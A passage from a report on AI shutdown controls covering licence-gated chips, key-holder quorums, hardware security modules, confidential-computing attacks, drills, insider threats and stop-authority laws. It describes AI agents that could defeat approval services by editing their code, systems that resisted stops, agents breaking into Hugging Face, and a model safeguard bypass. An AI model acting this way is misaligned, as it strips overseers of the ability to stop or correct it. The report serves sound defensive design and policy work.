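The other attack shuts down chips that should be running. A default-off design is less exposed to this than a remote kill switch, because it has no stop command for a hacker to steal and send. The FlexHEG design would also keep the circuit that destroys a tampered chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But an attacker could still destroy the keys, cut off the licence service or pressure the people who sign licences. Long licences and backup keys give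 the authorizer time to recover, but they also make it slower to stop the chips deliberately.

Quorums can make a shutdown easier, because if four of five holders must sign, any two can block renewal. With the illustrative 5% risk per holder from earlier, requiring four signatures instead of three raises the chance that an attacker can block every licence from 0.12% to 2.3%. Separate batch keys do not help either if the same people look after all of them. A guaranteed minimum speed would limit the damage, though a service running at 1% of normal capacity may be of little use to customers.

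Reber's warning about secret backdoors applies less to designs that anyone can inspect. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source, and propose that outsiders compare randomly chosen chips with the published plans. Openness makes a backdoor harder to hide and gives researchers a chance to find mistakes before production. But no one can repair a mistake in a circuit after the chip has left the factory, so the Clipper Chip remains an argument against the embedded design. Firmware is easier to repair, but an attacker could use the same update route to tamper with it.

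Reber also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. A quorum or an open design would not resolve this complaint, because an override is supposed to work even when the chip's user objects. The laboratory has little reason to worry about this, since it owns its chips and could choose its own key-holders. A hospital that depended on licences from a foreign government would have much more reason to worry.

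## How such designs are tested against insiders and compromised software

The laboratory's design now has a complete chain, from five key-holders through an HSM to chips that will not run without a licence. Testing it starts with a list of who might defeat it from inside. The table shows what each adversary could reach under four arrangements: settings in the console, the same settings behind a hardware-key login, a separate signature for each action, and chips that check licences themselves. In the table, the first two arrangements require two approvals and the other two require three signatures. In the last, the HSM itself checks the key-holders' signatures before it issues licences.

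| Adversary | Software settings | Hardware login | Per-action signing | Hardware enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holder who is bribed, coerced or deceived | One of two approvals | One of two approvals | One of three signatures | One of three signatures |
| Administrator of the approval service | The approver list, and so the whole decision | The same | The list of accepted public keys, and so the whole decision | The wording and delivery of requests, but no permissions |
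| Firmware signer at a manufacturer | Servers that run the firmware | Servers, and perhaps the security keys | Servers, and perhaps the approval devices | The HSM, and the licence check if it is in firmware |
| Guard or technician | Servers | Servers and unattended security keys | Servers and unattended approval devices | The same, plus power switches and cables |
| Chip supplier | The chips, though no approval depends on them | The same | The same | The enforcement point itself |
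| AI agent with wide software access | The whole decision | The whole decision, through an open session or the service's code | The whole decision, if it can change the service's code | The wording and delivery of requests, but no permissions |

Hardware enforcement reduces the power of administrators and AI agents the most, because they can no longer create a permission by editing a file. It doesn't protect against a corrupt key-holder, and it gives chip suppliers and firmware signers new power over the laboratory's decisions. Most of them work for other companies, so the laboratory can't interview them or watch them at work. This trade-off may still be worthwhile, particularly if the laboratory is mainly worried about its AI agents, but it changes what the laboratory needs to test.

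### Bribery and coercion

The quorum calculation assumed that an attacker would have to compromise each of the three key-holders separately. A gang may be able to coerce several at once, and requiring two people offers little protection if both are being coerced. In December 2004, robbers took hostage the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast. The two men went to work as usual the next day and helped the gang steal about £26.5 million in cash that evening.

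A delay helps more. The laboratory could wait 24 hours after the third signature before an unusual permission takes effect, such as one for a much larger run, and let any two key-holders cancel it during that time. The gang would then have to control its victims for another day and keep the other holders from noticing. Changes to the rules could take effect after a week. Stop orders should take effect immediately.

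Some alarm systems accept a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work normally but sends a silent alert. An approval device could accept one too, with the HSM withholding the licences while the device displayed the usual confirmation. Attackers who know about the code may demand both PINs. A frightened key-holder may also forget which is which, so key-holders would need to practise using the code.

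The risk of bribery depends partly on what a signature is worth. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a day on 10,000 chips is worth $720,000, which a briber would have to divide among three people. Control of the cluster for a year would be worth $263 million. Short permissions therefore give someone who wants computing power little reason to bribe the daily signers, and more reason to bribe the people who can change the rules. These sums are a poor guide to what an attacker might pay to have a particular model trained or released, which could be far more than the chips cost to rent.

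### What a certificate covers

An HSM supplier will usually offer the laboratory a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The standard itself refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 19790, for its requirements. These cover 11 areas at four levels, and atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, sets them out area by area. The areas most relevant to a key-holder's authority are these:

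| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate the module | Keys that people enter by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Separate roles, with no login required | May be unencrypted |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Operators who prove their role or identity | May be unencrypted |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that responds when someone opens a cover or door | Operators who prove their identity | Encrypted, sent over a trusted channel or split among several people |
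| 4 | An envelope that detects and responds to tampering, with defences against deliberately induced errors | Operators who prove their identity in more than one way | As at level 3 |

The HSM that issues the laboratory's licences should be certified to at least FIPS level 3, since the lower levels allow someone to enter a complete key unencrypted. "FIPS certified" is not enough by itself. For example, the sec-certs database contains a level 1 module that is pure software, with physical security listed as "N/A" because the module relies on whatever computer it runs on.

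An independent accredited laboratory does the testing. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the testers work through a list of assertions that must be true of the module. For each assertion, the vendor must supply specified evidence and the tester must carry out specified checks. US and Canadian officials then review the report and issue the certificate. This conformance testing establishes that the module meets the listed requirements, but it doesn't establish that a clever attacker would fail. It is still much better than a vendor's own assurance, and US agencies must treat data encrypted with unvalidated modules as unprotected.

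Certificates also go out of date. Under NIST's published timetable, modules certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list after September 21, 2026. US agencies may use those modules only in existing systems. A laboratory buying an HSM now should ask for the newer certificate.

No certificate of this kind covers the people, the ceremony or the rule. A level 4 HSM would issue ten million licences to an intruder who presented three valid signatures, and it would accept a single signature if somebody had set the quorum to one. The testers never meet the key-holders. They do not check whether two key-holders keep their devices in the same drawer, or whether anyone compared the public key at the generation ceremony with the one in the chips. The laboratory has to check all of this itself or pay someone else to do it.

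### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closer to measuring how hard a product is to attack. Its evaluators try to break the product and score each possible attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. In the general scoring table, a total of 14 to 19 means the attack requires an attacker with "moderate" potential, 20 to 24 means "high", and 25 or more means beyond high. Smart cards and some other hardware have their own tables.

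Suppose an attacker swaps a key-holder's approval device for a replica that records her PIN, then uses the stolen original. This attack might score roughly as follows for an outsider and for a technician who services the laboratory's equipment.

| Factor | Outsider | Points | Technician | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months to build the replica | 7 | The same | 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Proficient | 3 |
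| Knowledge | Restricted documents | 3 | Already has the documents | 0 |
| Access | Difficult | 10 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | Beyond high | 27 | Moderate | 15 |

The points for each answer come from the scheme, but the answers are illustrative, and real evaluators would argue over several of them. The 12-point gap comes entirely from access and knowledge, which employees get through their jobs. A product can therefore earn the highest rating for attack resistance because its evaluation assumes it is kept in a locked room. That rating would mean much less to a laboratory whose technicians have the key. Such assumptions are in the evaluation documents, which buyers probably read less often than the rating.

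The usual standard for AI laboratories is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five categories. The first is an amateur with about $1,000 and a few days. The third includes criminal syndicates and insiders, with up to $1 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. Each category has a matching security level, so a laboratory at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the third category. Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what level 5 would require in practice.

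Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to defeat a similar opponent, a covert private project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defeating a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

RAND's levels measure protection against the theft of a model's weights, which is only part of what an override needs. A laboratory could reach level 4 by locking its cluster away so thoroughly that two key-holders would need an hour to reach the override switches. The categories also describe attackers by headcount, money and time. An AI agent with a maintenance account fits them badly because it costs the attacker nothing, may run as hundreds of copies, and starts inside the system. It seems to belong in at least the third category, which includes insiders.

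### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Equipment costs can fall faster than anyone revises a score. The clearest recent case involves the trusted execution environment, a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the machine. Cloud companies sell it as confidential computing. Processors with this feature produce attestations, which a regulator or remote key-holder might use to decide whether to renew a cluster's licence.

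In autumn 2025, three sets of results showed that a person with brief physical access to a server could defeat this protection. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on machines with an older type of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the equipment for that attack cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The university also says data-centre maintenance staff could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace.

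In the third result, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to current machines. They spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and signing keys from a protected program on AMD's newest servers. They could then produce attestations for machines with no protection. They could also pass off an attestation from someone else's Nvidia hardware as their own, which let them run AI workloads unprotected while appearing to meet the requirements.

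Under Common Criteria, a fall in the price of attack equipment from $170,000 to $1,000 might change its rating from "bespoke" to "specialised", which takes three points off the attack's total score. That would be enough to move an attack from the high band to the moderate one without any change in the product.

The attack is somewhat harder than its price suggests. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a description of it as taking three minutes but also requiring control of the server's operating system. The attacker therefore needs the access of both the technician and the administrator in the adversary table. For the laboratory, these would normally be two people who would have to conspire, whereas the owner of a distant cluster employs both.

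The vendors did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the new research covered three recent generations of its Xeon server processors and that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigation. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for the two earlier attacks, but it noted that an integrity feature in some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. No software fix is available. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed this for their attack, and Chuang and colleagues relay Intel's view that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

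The companies had said in advance that physical attacks were out of scope. The weakness came from a deliberate trade-off between memory capacity and encryption strength. Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte, but with weaker encryption. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a general trend towards low overhead at the expense of resistance to physical attack. Customers must therefore trust the cloud operator to guard the hardware, though many bought the feature to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in several cryptocurrency services, where anyone could join a network from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation.

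A vendor can still fix a flaw that falls outside its threat model. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a different flaw in three series of its server processors. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, that attack also needed physical access and fell outside the threat model, but the company fixed it as an extra layer of defence. AMD probably acted this time because firmware could fix the flaw.

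Two attacks reported in 2026 are more worrying for the vendor because they need no physical access and so fall within the threat model. An attack called Fabricked let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret AMD's first processors with this protection use to derive their attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably make a vulnerable machine look fully updated.

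Attestation remains useful for the laboratory's own cluster, where it gives some protection against administrators and AI agents without physical access to the machines, provided that guards control the room and someone applies the updates. For a cluster whose owner might want to cheat, an attestation is weak evidence unless the person relying on it also knows where the machine is and who has physical access to it. Intel gives similar advice, and suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Since the disclosure, some services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed processors.

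None of this breaks the licensing designs directly. Petrie's main circuit stores only a public key, so it holds no secret that a thief could extract. FlexHEG does depend on secret keys, and Petrie and Aarne distinguish two levels of protection for them. Checking what a developer has already computed requires only an enclosure that shows when someone has tampered with it. Preventing a future violation requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets the keys, because evidence of tampering won't deter an owner who has decided to break the rules openly. Confidential computing as sold today provides neither level of protection, so an existing server cannot replace such an enclosure.

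### Checking what the supplier delivered

A dishonest supplier can build a weakness into equipment before selling it. From 1970, US and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold governments around the world machines whose messages the two agencies could read, as the *Washington Post* reported in 2020. Many of those customers presumably followed their procedures carefully, but this didn't remove the weakness from the machines.

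For chips, Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of what the factory delivers. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered and the laboratory inspects n of them, then

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one chip in ten has an altered licence check, a laboratory that inspects 30 chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If one in a hundred is altered, it must inspect 300 for a 95% chance, and if one in a thousand is altered, inspecting 300 gives a 26% chance. Inspection destroys the chip, so inspecting 300 would cost $9 million at an assumed $30,000 per chip.

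Sampling therefore suits Petrie's aim of preventing the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips. An attacker who wants to run a whole cluster has to alter much of it, which a small sample would probably reveal. Ten altered chips out of 10,000 are of little use for a large training run. The method depends on inspectors recognising an alteration when they see it and on the sample being random, so the laboratory, not the supplier, should pick the chips.

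Petrie and Aarne also warn that someone could divert chips from the production line before the factory adds the part that enforces the rules. Inspecting delivered chips would not reveal this. Putting the enforcing circuit on the same piece of silicon as the rest of the chip makes diversion harder, because the factory prints both together. Parts added to finished chips need closer supervision of the supply chain and are easier to detach.

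The laboratory's five approval devices and its HSM are harder to check, because a single altered unit matters and the laboratory cannot dismantle the units it will use. It could buy 20 approval devices from ordinary shops without saying what they are for, choose five at random and dismantle the other 15. This would expose a supplier that had altered every device. If only one of the 20 were bad, it would have a one-in-four chance of reaching a key-holder, where it could contribute one of the three signatures. A single HSM has no others whose agreement is also needed, which is a reason to split its job between two models from different manufacturers and make the chips require licences from both.

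### What a proof leaves open

Testing can show that the HSM rejected every bad request somebody thought to try. With five key-holders there are 32 possible combinations of signers, and an engineer could check in an afternoon that the HSM accepts the 16 with three or more and refuses the rest. But requests can also contain duplicate signatures, old messages or damaged data, with too many variations to test them all. A formal proof can cover every variation at once. It is a mathematical argument, usually checked by computer, that a program satisfies a precise statement such as "no licence leaves the HSM unless three different listed keys have signed the same message".

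Proofs of this kind are feasible for small programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, its developers proved that around 8,700 lines of its code matched their specification. The work took roughly 20 person-years. The core of Countersign's service is a tenth the size of that code, and the part of an HSM that counts signatures could be even smaller.

A proof holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 team assumed, among other things, that the processor and the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, worked correctly. The I-HITL theorems assume that the agent cannot press a button. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models through attestation, assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware can be trusted and leaves physical attacks and denial of service out of scope.

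Such exclusions are normal, and stating them helps readers. But an attacker would defeat a stop order through denial of service, which means preventing a message or a program from getting through, so a proof that excludes it covers forged orders but not blocked ones.

Testers should turn a proof's assumptions into a list of things to inspect. If the proof concerns source code, several people should compile that code independently and compare the results with what the HSM is running. If it assumes that only the key-holder can press the button, someone should check where she leaves the device at night. If it assumes that five keys belong to five people, an auditor should meet all five key-holders.

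### Hidden faults and drills

An override can fail even without an adversary. A breaker that has not moved for six years may have seized but still look normal, so nobody will know until two key-holders turn their keys. Engineers call this a hidden fault.

Suppose hidden faults occur at an average rate r and staff test the breaker at intervals T, repairing any fault they find. A fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it before the next test. The chance that the breaker fails when somebody needs it is therefore about

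rT / 2

With one hidden fault in 50 years, this gives 1% for yearly tests and 0.08% for monthly ones. The formula is accurate only when faults are rare compared with tests. IEC 61508, the main international standard for industrial safety electronics, groups safety functions into four bands by this percentage. On that measure alone, switching from yearly to monthly tests would move the breaker from the border between the two lowest bands into the second-highest.

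In the laboratory's circuit, both key switches must open and the breaker must then release, so a fault in any of the three can prevent a stop, and their risks add up. If all three have the same fault rate, the chance of failure is about 3% with yearly tests and 0.25% with monthly ones. A second breaker in the same power line would help, because either could cut the power. If the breakers' faults were independent, the chance that both had failed would be about 0.013% with yearly tests. If one fault in ten affected both, for example because the same contractor had adjusted them wrongly, it would be about 0.11%.

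The test also has to find the faults. Pressing a button and seeing a light come on may confirm that the switch works without showing that the breaker opens. If monthly tests miss a tenth of all hidden faults, and those faults persist until the laboratory replaces the equipment after ten years, the faults that the tests catch contribute 0.075% and the missed faults contribute 1%. Twelve superficial tests a year would then be no better than one thorough test.

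A thorough test requires cutting the power to a working cluster. Based on the earlier figures, each cut costs about $127,500 in lost work and idle time. Monthly drills would therefore cost about $1.5 million a year, or 0.6% of the value of the cluster's computing. Managers may well resent this. They could reduce the cost by scheduling most drills just after the run has saved its progress, or when maintenance would interrupt it anyway, as long as some drills come without warning.

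Each drill should produce at least four records.

| What to record | How the laboratory could measure it | What a bad result might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order until the last chip halts, with the time taken to reach two key-holders noted separately | Holders who do not answer at night, or a locked corridor |
| What kept running | Readings from power and network meters that the cluster's own software cannot alter | A second power feed, or a job at another site |
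| False stops | Every stop since the last drill that nobody meant to order, with its cause | Worn contacts, expired licences or a confusing alarm |
| Recovery time | From the decision to resume until the run is back at full speed | Missing key-holders, or servers that fail to restart |

A drill should also include attempts to do what the design forbids. Testers could submit last week's permission, a request with two signatures, or a request with three signatures, two of them from the same key. After a stop, they should try to restart the cluster from the console. A run that resumes by itself is a more serious finding than a slow stop.

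People can spoil a drill by preparing for it. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of four attack scenarios shortly before a June 2003 security test, whose results had looked suspiciously good. At the laboratory, a few people outside the key-holders' chain of command should choose when to hold the drill, and the key-holders should learn only afterwards that it was a drill, unless a surprise could endanger a customer.

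Even well-run drills give limited statistical evidence. Thirty successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take around 300 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly drills. The laboratory therefore needs reliability data for each component as well as drills. Manufacturers can gather that data from thousands of units. Drills mainly find mistakes in how the parts and people work together, which tend to show up in the first few attempts.

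### Why organisations miss warnings

Drills test honest people when nothing is wrong, so Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan studied past cases to learn how organisations fail when an insider turns against them. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), written mainly for nuclear facilities, they first advise against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. They also warn against relying on background checks or any single safeguard, and against believing that insiders will not conspire.

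One of their lessons is that organisations often see warning signs and misread them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism, and the FBI knew that he had exchanged emails with a radical preacher. A Senate investigation later found that his evaluations had described his fixation on extremism as useful research. Several people knew some of the facts, but each had a reason to leave the matter to somebody else, and an accusation would have been awkward to make and hard to prove.

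These are a small number of extreme cases, and warnings are always easier to recognise afterwards. Most employees who behave oddly never harm anyone. The guide includes no estimate of how many false alarms would result from acting on every sign, and it would be unfair to expect one. Its lessons are better read as warnings against comfortable assumptions than as a way to predict who will betray an employer.

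They apply readily to the laboratory. A colleague who notices that a key-holder has sudden debts, or is secretive about a new acquaintance, would have to report one of the five most trusted people in the company. The report might go to the head of training, who needs the key-holder's signature to keep the cluster running. Removing a key-holder permanently takes four signatures and looks like a finding of guilt, so people will tend to wait for proof.

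Temporarily suspending a key-holder without implying guilt would make it easier to act early on a warning, but it would also raise the chance of a lockout. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, suspending one of five holders while still requiring three signatures raises the chance of a lockout from 0.86% to 5.2%. In a group of seven with a quorum of four, one suspension raises it only from 0.27% to 1.6%. A larger group can therefore act on a warning with less risk of a lockout, which may matter as much as the group's effect on the odds of an attack. The laboratory could also routinely suspend each key-holder for two weeks every year, much as some banks require staff to take uninterrupted leave. Nobody could then read a suspension as an accusation, and colleagues would have a chance to notice anything that worked only while that person was there.

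## Who may order an override, and what the law requires

A successful drill shows that two key-holders can stop the laboratory's cluster, but not who is entitled to order a stop or whether the key-holders would have to obey a government that demanded one. The people who can physically stop a run are often not the ones with the right to order it. A minister, for example, may have full legal power to halt a run and still need somebody in the building to turn a key.

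A dispute in June 2026 was almost entirely about the right to order an override. Anthropic had released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public and given a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do much the same. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass.

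*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses this episode to separate four questions about stopping an AI system: what somebody can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Anthropic could always have cut off access, but the other three questions had no agreed answer. The government relied on export-control law because no US law written for AI lets anyone halt a running system.

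People who are able and allowed to stop a machine may still fail to act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later. The laboratory should therefore give named people on each shift the duty, as well as the power, to stop a dangerous run.

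### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied how often people stop harmful AI systems and what is missing when nobody does. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents because he had used them to develop his questions.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They decided whether AI was central to each harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Where a stop was feasible but something was missing, the coding distinguished a missing technology from a missing legal authority. Perez resolved disagreements under rules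 he had registered beforehand, and judged many of the hardest cases himself.

AI was central to 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the system stopped in the following ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or another private institution | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
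| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm would seldom appear in it. The 80% is therefore not the chance that an attempted stop will fail.

In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez attributes the other 632 to gaps in legal authority (506) or technology (126). This is his main evidence that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem, but it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule automatically counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 had counted as technical gaps, the legal share would have been 28% instead of 80%. Perez discloses the rule and tests a milder change, which affects only cases where the two models had disagreed and lowers the legal share to 68%.

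The result is the opposite for systems that act on their own. Of the 35 such incidents in which something was missing, 30 lacked the technology. That supports building better off-switches, although 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, the kind of system most likely to run in a data centre.

The coding was also uncertain. The models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

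He found only two systems that resisted a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The other was Grok, in its replies about South Africa, which is a doubtful case because xAI traced those replies to an unauthorized edit of the prompt. The data end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they are of little use for estimating how often the most capable agents will resist.

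### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

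Each covered company would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
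- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would not get its own button or direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify its compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

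A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe its entire annual revenue from the system after 25 days.

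The bill requires the capability to shut a system down, but it does not require hardware to enforce the shutdown or a person to be present for it. The laboratory's console would probably meet the requirement. Anyone who could alter the console, including an AI agent, could then defeat a lawful order from the Secretary. The inspection might reveal this, but it happens only after the company has confirmed a shutdown, and the bill does not require a drill beforehand.

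Another provision excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That is sensible for a fault found in a drill, since a company that expected a fine might avoid looking for faults. But the provision also covers a defect that appears during an emergency, when a month would be far too long.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied to the two events that prompted it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as problems the bill addresses. But the attack began in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet. In Anthropic's case, officials knew that a person could get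 around the safeguards, which does not clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. The laboratory's own training run would probably not be covered either, because an unreleased model has no outside users and earns nothing.

A rival bill also introduced in July, the Frontier Act, would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would cover training and could be used before an incident occurred, but officials would have to judge a danger that had not yet materialised. The bill would also create an official who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies.

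Neither bill had become law by early October 2026. The Kill Switch Act was with a House subcommittee, and WLRN had reported in September that the House would soon recess until after the midterm elections. President Trump had dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slower pace and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

### Stop buttons in European and Asian law

Other countries already have laws about stopping AI. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that seven contain binding requirements to stop something, but only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The table lists them alongside the two US bills.

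| Law or bill | Who may decide on a stop | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system, and the person it assigns to oversee the system | Reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed | Adopted, but postponed |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | In force |
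| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and the responsible state agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The US commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a physical control. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The "similar procedure" can be software, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. It also gives no public authority the power to press the button. The organisation using the system must suspend its use if there is reason to suspect a danger, but that organisation relies largely on instructions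 written by the provider, which has a financial interest in keeping it as a customer.

The article also contains a two-person rule. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles the laboratory's requirement for several signatures, but no device has to enforce it, so an organisation could comply with two accounts and an approval page. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

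The European Commission can separately require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns whether a model is on the market, so it does not readily extend to a training run or a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

None of the forty documents covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system runs on. A laboratory that installed key-operated breakers, or bought chips that need licences, would therefore be doing more than the law requires.

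The laws also don't specify who may restart a system. Aviation has a fuller procedure. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes. They set no date for its return and allowed it to fly again only once they had specified the repairs every aircraft needed. Likewise, if a regulator ordered the laboratory to stop a run, the three key-holders who normally permit runs should not permit a restart until the regulator has accepted evidence that the danger has been removed.

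### Who should hold the keys

The Kill Switch Act would give a regulator the right to order a stop but leave every key with the developer. Another law could instead give some of the keys to somebody else, so that enforcing an order would not depend on the developer's cooperation.

| Who holds the keys | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | It knows the system best and can act within minutes | It loses money by stopping |
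| The developer and a regulator | Somebody without a commercial interest can act | A government may stop companies it dislikes and spare its allies |
| An independent body | It needs neither the revenue nor a minister's approval | It may be slow, and depends on others for information |
| Several states | No single government controls the outcome | They may fail to agree |

The developer's conflict of interest goes beyond lost revenue, because the developer also produces most of the evidence. It designs the tests, interprets the results and decides what outsiders see. Perez notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or deployment in some circumstances, but not for halting a model already running.

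A regulator brings a different danger, because outsiders may be unable to judge whether it is protecting the public or punishing a company. They could not judge this in June, when the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify its directive. Courts offer some protection, though a determined government can work around them. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the ban treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the first court's order.

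Perez proposes that an emergency order should give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the government shows again that it is needed. The Kill Switch Act provides for court review but sets no expiry date.

A regulator's orders would also need authentication. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A convincing telephone call could fool the laboratory's key-holders in a similar way. A regulator could prevent this by signing its orders with a private key if the laboratory already has the matching public key.

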